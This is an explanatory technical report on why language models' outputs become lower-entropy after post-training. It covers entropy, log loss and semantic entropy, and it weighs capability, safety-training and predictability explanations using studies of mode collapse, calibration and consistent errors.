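# Why language models' outputs become lower-entropy: capability, safety training or predictability

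## What output entropy measures, and the drop to be explained

A language model's output entropy measures how much its answers vary when it is given the same prompt many times. Today's chat models have far lower output entropy than the models their developers started from, and researchers disagree about why. Even models from different companies can give nearly the same answer. The forum post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* reports that OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all responded to "Tell me a funny joke" with the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. Asked for a "#1 fact about the ocean", all three described how much of the world's oxygen it produces.

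Language Log's *ChatGPT has a sense of humor (sort of)* reports that the researchers Jentzsch and Kersting sent 1,008 joke prompts to an early ChatGPT and got the atoms joke 119 times. It came fourth, behind jokes about a scarecrow, a tomato and a maths book, and those four made up half of everything the system produced. Still, one shared joke is only anecdotal evidence. When the forum author asked each model for five more, only one joke turned up twice. In Axios' *AI asks* (2025), Claude and Meta AI gave the same library joke when asked for the funniest joke, but ChatGPT and Gemini gave different ones.

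*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) supports this impression with a larger count. Parikh put 96 questions with one-word answers to 105 models, up to eight times each. "Name a tree" produced *oak* in 95% of answers, and even the open-ended "Pick a word" produced *serendipity* in 46%. People's answers vary more. In an older survey of American undergraduates, 31% gave oak first. Over the 20 categories that the survey and the census share, the top answer took 69% of the models' replies and 36% of people's. The comparison is loose, because the students were listing as many examples as they could. Word frequency alone does not explain the models' uniformity. Parikh calculated that a program drawing from the same answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text would give the models' favourite 12% of the time on average, against the 63% observed.

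These figures combine agreement between models with repetition within one model, but output entropy depends only on repetition. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered *gouda* in all eight runs, so its answers had no variety even though most other models answered differently. Agreement between models matters mainly as a clue to causes, since models whose outputs had narrowed for unrelated reasons would be less likely to give the same word.

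### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a special token that marks the end. The draw is called sampling. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

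p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Because sampling is random, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it keeps giving the same one, either the model assigns most of the probability to that answer or whoever runs the model has made the sampling less random.

The usual way to narrow the distribution over next tokens is to lower the temperature, a setting T that raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, nothing changes. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent become roughly 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Another method is truncation. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

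All of these settings make outputs more alike without changing the model, so a fair comparison between two models has to hold them fixed, which is often impossible with commercial services. When Parikh repeated the census with a request for temperature 0, the spread of answers did not change on 47 of the 105 services, which suggests that they ignore the setting. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also affects the results. Of 25 models that let users switch it off, 22 gave more conventional answers with the service's default setting than with reasoning off. An outsider therefore cannot always tell whether low entropy comes from the model's probabilities or from the service's settings. The strongest evidence comes from models whose weights are public, because researchers can control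 the sampling and read the probabilities directly.

### Entropy and log loss

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A certain outcome carries no surprise, an outcome with a one-in-two chance carries 1 bit, and a one-in-a-hundred outcome carries about 6.6. Entropy is the average surprise of a draw:

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

For probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the four terms are 0.53, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.33, which add up to about 1.85 bits. For 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, the sum is about 0.24 bits. Both distributions allow four outcomes, but in the second nearly every draw gives the same one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the first distribution's entropy from 1.85 bits to 1.56. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives the number of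 equally likely outcomes that would be just as uncertain, which is 3.6 for the first distribution and 1.2 for the second.

Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, uses the same surprises but takes the text from somewhere else, usually from people. If q describes what people write and p is the model, then

output entropy: H(p) = average of −log p(y), with y drawn from the model
log loss: L(q, p) = average of −log p(y), with y drawn from people's text

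A model with low entropy does not necessarily predict well. Suppose that people continue a certain sentence in four ways, with frequencies of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an entropy and a log loss of 1.85 bits. A model that assigns 97 percent to the most common continuation and 1 percent to each of the others has an entropy of only 0.24 bits, but its log loss is about 4 bits, because 60 percent of the time the next token is one to which it assigned 1 percent.

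Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) turn this comparison into a test in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They call a model entropy-calibrated when its entropy over its own generations equals its log loss on human text. In the ordinary sense, a model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a 70 percent probability should be right. Entropy calibration applies the same idea to free text, which has too many possible outputs to check one by one.

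### Human text, the model's own text, and meaning

Papers use the phrase "the model's entropy" for at least three different quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from that.

One measure is entropy on human-written text. The researcher feeds the model a passage and records how spread out its next-token distribution is at every position. Each next token comes from the passage rather than from the model's own output. Log loss uses the same procedure but is based on the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so a model that puts most of its probability on a different token has low entropy and high log loss at that position.

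Another measure is entropy over text the model generates itself, which is what this report means by output entropy. Each generated token becomes context for the next, so the text may drift into passages unlike anything people write. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that in two early models, one of them GPT-2, the entropy of generated text rises as the text gets longer. Cao and colleagues found the same in models of up to about 70 billion parameters that had no training beyond text prediction. They suggest that when the model draws a rare token, the context becomes unfamiliar, which makes the next predictions more spread out. Over human text, by contrast, log loss stayed flat or fell slightly.

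*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports the opposite trend, with entropy per token usually falling as an answer goes on. The two results may not conflict, because Yang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, which cuts off the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rise. This truncation is a likely reason for the disagreement, but it isn't established, because the tasks also differed.

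The remaining quantity is the variety of meanings among the answers. Measuring it requires a way to tell when two answers mean the same thing, which token probabilities alone do not provide.

### From tokens to whole answers

By the chain rule, the entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each averaged over the possible text before that token.

H(Y₁ … Y_N | x) = H(Y₁ | x) + H(Y₂ | x, Y₁) + … + H(Y_N | x, Y₁ … Y_{N−1})

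If a model opens a joke with "Why" or "What", each with probability one half, the first token contributes 1 bit of entropy. "Why" is followed by one of four equally likely tokens, which adds 2 bits, and "What" is always followed by the same token, which adds none, so the second token contributes 1 bit on average. The total is 2 bits. Calculating the entropy directly from the five possible two-token openings (four with probability 1/8, one with probability 1/2) gives the same figure.

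Dividing by the number of tokens and exponentiating gives the branching factor, the measure that Yang and colleagues use:

B = exp( H(Y₁ … Y_N | x) / N ), with H in nats

In the joke example, 2 bits over two tokens is 1 bit per token, which gives a branching factor of 2. A tree that splits into B branches at every token has B^N complete answers after N tokens. Real models branch unevenly, so B is the number of branches per token in a regular tree with the same total uncertainty. Yang and colleagues estimate B from 50 sampled answers per prompt, a small sample that introduces some error. They find that further training typically divides the branching factor by two to five. Because the effect compounds with each token, halving the branching factor over an answer of 100 tokens divides the effective number of answers by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

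That calculation assumes answers of equal length, but further training also changes length. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) measured both the branching factor and whole-answer entropy, which includes uncertainty about where an answer will stop. They compared three pairs of models before and after tuning on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories, with 100 prompts per task and 100 answers to each. The branching factor fell in all twelve comparisons and whole-answer entropy in ten. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, whole-answer entropy fell from 487 to 57 nats on mathematics but rose from 692 to 892 nats on stories, even though the branching factor for stories dropped from 8.7 to 2.2. Entropy rose because the stories got longer; the published figures imply about 330 tokens before tuning and 1,100 after. Before tuning, the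 model often treated the prompt as a fragment and continued it briefly without writing a story.

The fall in entropy per token is general in these data, but the fall per answer depends on the task. Which measure matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The hundreds of small wording choices in a long story can add up to a lot of entropy even if every story has the same plot.

### When the wording varies and the meaning does not

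Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give a simple case. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats, exactly what it would be if the three answers were Paris, Rome and London. But the first two mean the same. Grouped by meaning, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33 nats. That second figure is the semantic entropy. With c standing for a group of answers that share a meaning,

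p(c | x) = sum of p(y | x) over all answers y in c
SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Kuhn and colleagues sample a set of answers and use a smaller language model to judge whether the answers in each pair imply each other, given the question. They put answers that do into one group. On 300 answers they labelled by hand, the smaller model was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

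Grouping errors can change the result. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups, so the score indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any. A low score also doesn't mean that the answer is true, because a model trained on a common misconception can repeat it every time, with a semantic entropy of zero.

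Entropy is even harder to measure for stories and poems, since no two mean quite the same thing. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, ask for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and have another model label each one on eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. They compute the entropy of each attribute's labels and average the results. This kind of measure detects repetition that a reader of any single text would miss. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports such repetition in 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The poems looked varied when read one at a time but reused a small set of words, opening phrases and rhymes.

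Other researchers measure similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar content near each other. This was the main method of *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which covered more than 70 models and found that outputs strongly resembled each other, both within a single model and between models. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found that many pairs of metaphors expressing different ideas also passed the earlier paper's similarity threshold. Answers to the same prompt in the earlier data passed it two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some of the repetition is real, but less than the raw similarity figures suggest. The census of one-word answers doesn't have this problem, because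 two words either match or don't, but it leaves out longer answers.

When a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers even though many others would be acceptable, researchers call it mode collapse. The term describes the result without specifying the cause.

### Base models and the stages of post-training

A base model is the result of the first and by far the largest part of training, in which the model learns only to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Training lowers the model's log loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to text that people wrote. This encourages the model to give some probability to many continuations. It does not specifically train the model to answer questions, so a base model may continue a question with more questions. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers publish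 intermediate versions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the smaller Olmo 3 base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens, then on a further 100 billion from a second mixture, and then to handle longer documents.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example answers to prompts. SFT uses the same log loss as before, but on a much narrower range of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, lists about 2.1 million examples, including some 311,000 reasoning problems with checkable answers, 228,000 examples of tool use and 186,000 of Python programming. Other language models wrote many of the answers. The sources for the conversational version of Olmo 3 include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

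In preference tuning, human raters or another model mark one of two answers as better, and training makes answers like it more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the ratings, then train the language model to give answers that score well, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 used 200,000 to 260,000 such pairs, depending on the version.

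Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. The model writes attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes the method as a way to train on prompts whose answers can be checked, and applies it to school and competition mathematics. Olmo 3's training used about 105,000 prompts at this stage and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. This kind of reward does not depend on variety, so a model that finds one correct solution and always repeats it scores as well as a model that finds ten, whereas log loss would penalise it for the nine it left out.

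Developers order the training stages differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists another open model, Apertus 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. Olmo 3 also has a line called RL-Zero that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Comparing pipelines that skip or reorder a stage gives some idea of what that stage does.

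Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful outputs. It need not be a separate stage, since some of it consists of example refusals in the fine-tuning data and some of preference pairs in which the harmless answer is preferred. Springer and colleagues list safety as one aim of supervised fine-tuning, along with helpfulness, formatting and following instructions. The literature often doesn't distinguish safety training from the rest of post-training. Yang and colleagues follow common usage in calling a model "aligned" if it has had any instruction tuning or RLHF. Their finding that alignment lowers the branching factor therefore applies to post-training as a whole, and doesn't show how much of the drop comes from safety data.

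### Three explanations

Post-trained language models produce lower-entropy outputs than their base models, given the same prompt and sampling settings. The drop is clearest in per-token entropy, and on many prompts the outputs also vary less in meaning.

According to the capability explanation, entropy falls because the model gets better at picking out the right output. For example, a model that can't solve an equation may spread its probability over many wrong answers, but once it can solve the equation, it can put most of that probability on the correct one.

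According to the safety explanation, training against harmful outputs removes some outputs the model would otherwise have produced and shifts their probability to the rest. Broad enough training may also make the model avoid harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

The predictability explanation attributes the drop in entropy to the text the model learns to produce, which is more regular than open-web text regardless of what the model knows. In the most direct statement of this view, Springer and colleagues say that the fine-tuning data cover a narrow range of content, and that the model learns this narrowness along with the good behaviour the data were meant to teach.

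More than one of the three explanations can apply to the same output. Safety training causes a refusal, but if the example refusals used in training all open with the same apology, the opening is also very easy to predict. The question is how much of the drop in entropy each explanation accounts for, and on which tasks.

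## The case that greater capability lowers entropy

Greater capability could lower entropy in two ways. A model that predicts text better is less uncertain about each word, and a model that can solve a problem should give one answer to it rather than several. Both arguments are partly sound, but they apply to different prompts, and neither explains every prompt on which chat models repeat themselves.

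### Better prediction of text

According to the argument from prediction, a better predictor should tend to have narrower next-token distributions. Training a base model lowers its log loss, which has a floor above zero because people's writing is varied. A model approaches that floor by using more of the information in the context, and using more information lowers entropy on average.

The floor comes from an identity. With q for what people write and p for the model, as before,

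L(q, p) = H(q) + D(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of what people write. D(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂ [q(i)/p(i)] over people's continuations. It measures the extra surprise from the gap between the model's probabilities and people's frequencies, and is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The identity follows from writing −log₂ p(i) as −log₂ q(i) + log₂ [q(i)/p(i)] and averaging both sides over people's continuations.

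In the earlier example of a sentence with four continuations, the model that put 97 percent probability on the most common one had a log loss of about 4 bits. Of these, 1.85 are the entropy of the text, which no model can remove, and the other 2.16 or so are divergence.

The identity alone doesn't show that entropy falls as prediction improves. To remove its divergence, the model in the example would have to raise its entropy from 0.24 bits to 1.85. A model that began by giving all four continuations equal probability would have to lower its entropy, from 2 bits to 1.85. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that weak predictors usually start by spreading probability too widely.

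Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, offer an informal reason and a proof for a simplified case. The informal reason is that log loss heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to a word that then occurs, so a small model that can't tell which word is coming does best to spread its probability widely. For the proof, they treat the weaker model as an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. A 1-gram model ignores the context and uses only the overall frequency of each word. A 2-gram model looks at one preceding word. If P(x) is the frequency of the preceding word x and P(y | x) is the distribution of the word after it, then

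entropy of 2-gram model = Σ P(x) H(P(y | x)) ≤ H(Σ P(x) P(y | x)) = entropy of 1-gram model

The inequality holds because entropy is concave, so a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its components have on average. The 1-gram model mixes the distributions that the 2-gram model keeps separate.

A simple example is a language with three letters, in which B follows A 80 percent of the time, C follows B 80 percent of the time, and A follows C 80 percent of the time. The other two letters split the remaining 20 percent equally. All three letters are equally common, so a model that ignores context has an entropy of 1.58 bits per letter, while one that uses the preceding letter has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The same reasoning applies each time a model uses n + 1 words of context instead of n.

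This follows from a general result in information theory that conditioning on more information never raises entropy on average, though it can in a particular case. For example, a model that recognises the opening of a famous speech can assign nearly all its probability to the next line, but if it also detects that the passage is a parody, it should spread that probability over more continuations.

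The proof also assumes that each model's probabilities match the true frequencies, given the context it can use. Real small models have other faults, so the claim needs checking against data. Chang and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open base models of several sizes trained on the same data. On about 9 million tokens of Wikipedia text, average entropy fell steadily as model size increased. In 90.2% of contexts, the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had higher entropy than the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

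This is good evidence that better predictors usually make narrower predictions on human-written text, but it doesn't directly measure how varied the models' own writing is.

Chang and colleagues then tried to estimate the floor for each context by plotting entropy against model size and extending the curve to a model of infinite size. They took the value it approached as the inherent uncertainty of the next word, and any entropy above it as a sign that the model had not learned enough. When a model predicts the name of a film's screenwriter, its distribution may be wide because it hasn't learned the answer, and the distribution narrows in larger models. At the start of a sentence, the distribution may be just as wide, but it stays wide at every model size because many sentences could come next.

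They used the estimates to set the top-p threshold separately at each token, cutting more candidate tokens when the excess entropy was high. In tests of factual accuracy and variety, this method beat ordinary top-p sampling over the whole range of settings. A version that treated all entropy as ignorance did worse, which suggests that the distinction is real.

The estimated floor is rough, because the formula for the curve doesn't allow entropy to rise with size and a model of only 70 million parameters predicts the shape of the curve for each context. Chang and colleagues say that the entropy of even the 6.9-billion-parameter model is far from the estimated floor.

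Better prediction can lower a model's entropy to that of human text, but not below it. It can therefore explain the drop from a base model to a chat model only to the extent that the base model's entropy was higher than that of human text. Any further drop must come from a change in what the model is trained to produce. How closely models' entropy matches that of human text is a separate empirical question.

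### Questions with one right answer

Chat models are mostly trained to answer questions, and many questions have only one right answer. Until a model has learned that answer, its responses are usually spread across many plausible wrong ones; afterwards, they differ only in wording. As a model improves, it learns the answers to more questions, so the average entropy of its outputs falls.

Suppose a model's answers have an average entropy of 0.2 bits on questions it gets right and 2 bits on questions it gets wrong. If its accuracy rises from 40 to 80 percent, its average entropy falls from 1.28 bits to 0.56, even if the average within each group stays the same. In the argument from prediction, entropy can fall only to the level of human writing. Here it can fall further, because a model that can do a hard sum should give only one answer, even though people may give many.

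The argument depends on right answers being more concentrated than wrong ones, and several studies of mathematics support this. *REWIND* (2026) sampled 20 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 problems. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones had higher average token entropy 88% of the time, and on 56% of these problems the gap was at least 70%. Because this compares responses to the same problem, the gap can't be explained by hard problems alone producing both more errors and more entropy.

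*Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) compared final answers, which removes the effect of wording. It sampled 40 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All four gave more distinct answers in the cases they got wrong, and the number of distinct answers rose with the difficulty of the problem. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) found the same pattern within single lines of reasoning on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. When a model reached the right answer, its intermediate answers were more alike.

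Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about altered versions of the real world, OpenAI and Google models scored lower where their responses had higher average entropy. But each data point combined a model with a set of rules, so harder rules could have both lowered scores and raised entropy.

Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) test the effect of model size more directly in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*. They measured the entropy of the answer token in six Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas. Most questions had ten options. In the largest models, right answers clustered near zero entropy and wrong answers had visibly higher values. In the smallest, the distributions for right and wrong answers were flatter and overlapped.

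Sychev and colleagues summarise the separation with ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means that entropy doesn't help tell wrong answers from right ones. ROC AUC was 0.70 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.77 for the model with 72 billion. It rose in every subject area except psychology, where it stayed at 0.77. In mathematics it rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and in law from 0.58 to 0.69.

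These results fit the capability explanation well, since the larger Qwen models' outputs were most concentrated on the questions they got right. But size isn't enough by itself, because a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored only 0.52, hardly better than chance. Entropy generally predicted errors better on questions that needed little reasoning, which suggests that it mostly reflects missing facts.

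The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was also worse calibrated than the 1.5-billion one. It could still have a higher AUC because AUC depends only on the order of the answers, so it wouldn't change if the model were far too confident about all of them. All four models that Sychev and colleagues checked for calibration were overconfident when their entropy was low. So the concentration in the largest model reflects both knowledge and confidence that its accuracy doesn't justify.

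None of this shows how post-training changes a base model. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) finds that entropy during reasoning is more closely linked to the correctness of the answer in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. We would expect this if tuning removed entropy mainly where the model had found the answer, but the result doesn't rule out a general narrowing as well.

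### Uncertainty stated in the answer

A model can express uncertainty and still have low-entropy outputs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, explained this in a comment about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. If a user asks whether something is true and the model assigns it an 80 percent probability, the intended behaviour is to answer "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" 80 percent of the time and "No" the rest.

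A user normally sees one answer, and can't tell from a single "No" that the model would usually have answered "Yes". Suppose a model assigns 80 percent probability to "Yes" on each of 100 questions, and "Yes" is right for 80 of them. If it samples its answers in proportion to those probabilities, it will get about 68 right, 64 by answering "Yes" and 4 by answering "No". If it always answers "Yes", it will get 80 right. If it always answers "Probably", the user can tell how far to trust the answer.

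Sampling in proportion to confidence gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per question, while always answering "Probably" or always answering "Yes" gives zero. A flat "Yes" leaves out the model's uncertainty. "Probably" includes the uncertainty in the answer itself, so a model can be entirely honest about what it doesn't know while giving the same answer every time.

Christiano didn't think text-davinci-002 was good enough to achieve the intended behaviour. He expected it to say "Yes" every time. He also listed cases where variety is useful, such as when users choose among several drafts or when a program takes a majority vote over several attempts at a problem.

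His argument shows that low entropy can be the right policy for an uncertain model, but it doesn't show that the model has become more knowledgeable. In the example, the model is 80 percent sure throughout. Its entropy falls from 0.72 bits to zero because its task changes from producing a plausible continuation to giving the best single answer. Christiano suggested that much of fine-tuning consists of teaching a model to stick to the answer it would give at temperature zero, since that answer is most likely to be right or reasonable. A model could learn to do this without learning any new facts.

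How much of the drop in entropy to credit to capability depends on whether tuning gave the model new knowledge or only got it to commit to its best guess. Either change can improve accuracy on a benchmark, so the score alone can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, one can check whether the base model already ranked the right answer first. If it did, tuning has only changed how the model uses what it knew.

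### Variety that knowledge does not remove

Some prompts have many good answers even for someone who knows everything relevant to them. Let Y be a good answer to a prompt x, drawn at random if there are several, and let K be the relevant facts that a model doesn't know. Then

H(Y | x) = I(Y; K | x) + H(Y | x, K)

The term I(Y; K | x), called mutual information, is the entropy that learning K would remove on average. H(Y | x, K) is the entropy that would remain. In the three-letter language, a model that ignores the context has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next letter. Learning the preceding letter removes 0.66 bits and leaves 0.92. Statisticians call the removable part epistemic uncertainty and the rest aleatoric uncertainty, though for many prompts the rest comes more from free choice than from chance.

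Knowledge can remove all the entropy from a model's answer about the capital of France, but not from a simulated toss of a fair coin. When a user asks for a toss, the ideal output has exactly 1 bit of entropy, and no further knowledge reduces it. A model that wrongly believed the coin landed heads 90 percent of the time would have an entropy of 0.47 bits, and would have to raise it after learning the truth. Always answering "heads" would bring the entropy to zero without showing any knowledge of coins. If the user instead asks for the probability of heads, a good model should say one half every time, so the same knowledge leads to an answer with no entropy.

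A request for a baby's name falls in between. A model that knows more about names can avoid those that clash with the surname or mean something unfortunate in the family's language. Suppose a weak model picks with equal probability from 4,000 names, of which only 1,000 would suit. Learning which ones suit would reduce its entropy from about 12 bits to 10. If the stronger model then suggests the same name to everyone, its better knowledge of which names suit doesn't explain the loss of the other 10 bits. Each family may still be happy with the suggestion. The repetition becomes a problem only when thousands of families get the same name, and a reward that scores one answer at a time doesn't penalize it.

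Christiano's point also applies to contested moral questions. Asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, a well-informed model might always set out the main considerations and say that thoughtful people disagree. Its answers would vary little in meaning, which could reflect real knowledge of the debate. If it always took the same side, the low entropy would reflect knowledge only if the question had a right answer and the model had good grounds for it. Many philosophers think some moral questions have right answers, so we can't rule this out in advance. But the model's consistency isn't evidence that its verdict reflects knowledge, since a model trained to repeat a verdict would be just as consistent.

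Greater capability can raise the entropy of a model's proofs. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying known primes together and adding one, and Euler proved it by showing that the sum of the primes' reciprocals grows without limit. A weak model that can produce only Euclid's proof will always use that one, while a stronger model that can produce three proofs, each with equal probability, has 1.58 bits of entropy from the choice of proof alone. The conclusion is the same every time, so whether entropy rises or falls depends on whether one measures the conclusion or the proof.

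Programming shows this in practice. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) sampled 200 answers per question to test whether models give consistent answers when they know and varied ones when they don't. Entropy helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it became a worse guide as the models got larger, because the larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked. The researchers concluded that the entropy of a model's answers isn't a robust measure of whether it knows the answer.

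Some of the most striking cases of repetition don't fit the view that capability is the whole explanation. If it were, entropy would fall mainly on questions that a model had learned to answer, and would stay level or rise where there were many good answers. "Pick a word" has no single right answer, yet nearly half of the answers in Parikh's census were *serendipity*. Cheng and colleagues found that tuning reduced the branching factor for stories as well as for mathematics.

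A defender of the capability explanation can reply that a skilled writer also rejects many continuations that a poor one would accept, and that base models often drift into text that doesn't work as a story. Removing that text would lower entropy and improve the stories. But this only explains the loss of bad continuations, not why a model that could write a thousand good openings keeps producing the same few.

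### Whether errors become more consistent

The argument about right answers doesn't cover the questions a model still gets wrong. If more capable models gave more varied wrong answers to a question, that would offset some of the drop in entropy, but if they gave the same wrong answer every time, low entropy would become a less reliable sign of knowledge.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report evidence of scattering. They ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into two parts,

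error = bias² + variance

where bias is the error of the model's average response and variance is the extra error that comes from runs differing from each other. They define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has an incoherence of zero.

For multiple-choice questions, each run produces probabilities for the options, and the average response f̄ is the geometric mean of these distributions, rescaled to add up to one. Squared bias is D(y ‖ f̄) and variance is the average of D(f̄ ‖ f), where y is the correct answer and f is the distribution from a single run. Suppose there are two options, and one run gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.2. The average response is 50–50, so the squared bias is 1 bit, the variance is 0.32 bits, and the incoherence is 24 percent.

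Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge and software repairs. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also split each question's runs into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs were still more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. As Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

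This need not contradict the capability explanation, even though modern models owe much of their ability to long reasoning, and long reasoning here goes with more scattered errors. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the outputs become less varied. Suppose a small model's error is 0.50, with 0.30 from bias and 0.20 from variance, and a large model's error is 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 40 to 60 percent, but variance has fallen by more than two thirds. Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and that on the hardest questions their bias shrank faster than their variance.

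The study's measure also differs from output entropy. If every run gives two options equal probability, the variance between runs is zero, yet an answer sampled from those probabilities would change half the time. This is close to Christiano's case because the frontier models in the study had to give probabilities for the options, so a model that honestly reported the same doubt in every run would count as fully consistent.

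The paper's critics mostly object to its conclusions about AI risk, but some of their points apply here. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that several apparent exceptions look like noise. It also points out that a model with hardly any error could be almost entirely "incoherent" by the paper's definition. A reply on behalf of the paper's team accepted some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team measured.

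Two other posts question what the measure captures. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results would also fit a hypothesis unrelated to the models under test, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single figure combines failures with different causes. The finding about reasoning length has held up better than the one about size, and even the first post's author didn't dispute it.

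Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors on short factual questions. They called a model's wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all meant the same thing as it did. Across five Qwen2.5 models and four Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, but a greater share of those errors were self-consistent. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely, so the share would probably be lower at a temperature of 1.

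The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Tan and colleagues asked for facts that a model either recalls or doesn't, which leaves little room for reasoning errors. Hägele and colleagues also found that errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent as models grew larger. The scattered errors appeared on hard questions with long reasoning, where one wrong step can lead each attempt to a different answer.

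The capability explanation predicts the fall in inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors make it harder to infer knowledge from low entropy. When Tan and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect Llama 3.1 8B's errors on science questions, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones, on the same scale from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect. That failure is partly built into the definition, since the samples agree on a self-consistent error. But it means that a model can lose entropy by settling on a wrong answer as well as a right one. Tan and colleagues don't know why this happens, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training may be responsible.

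Agreement between different models raises a similar difficulty. Capable models should agree on right answers, because there is usually only one, but they also agree on wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when both models in a pair got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to have chosen the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

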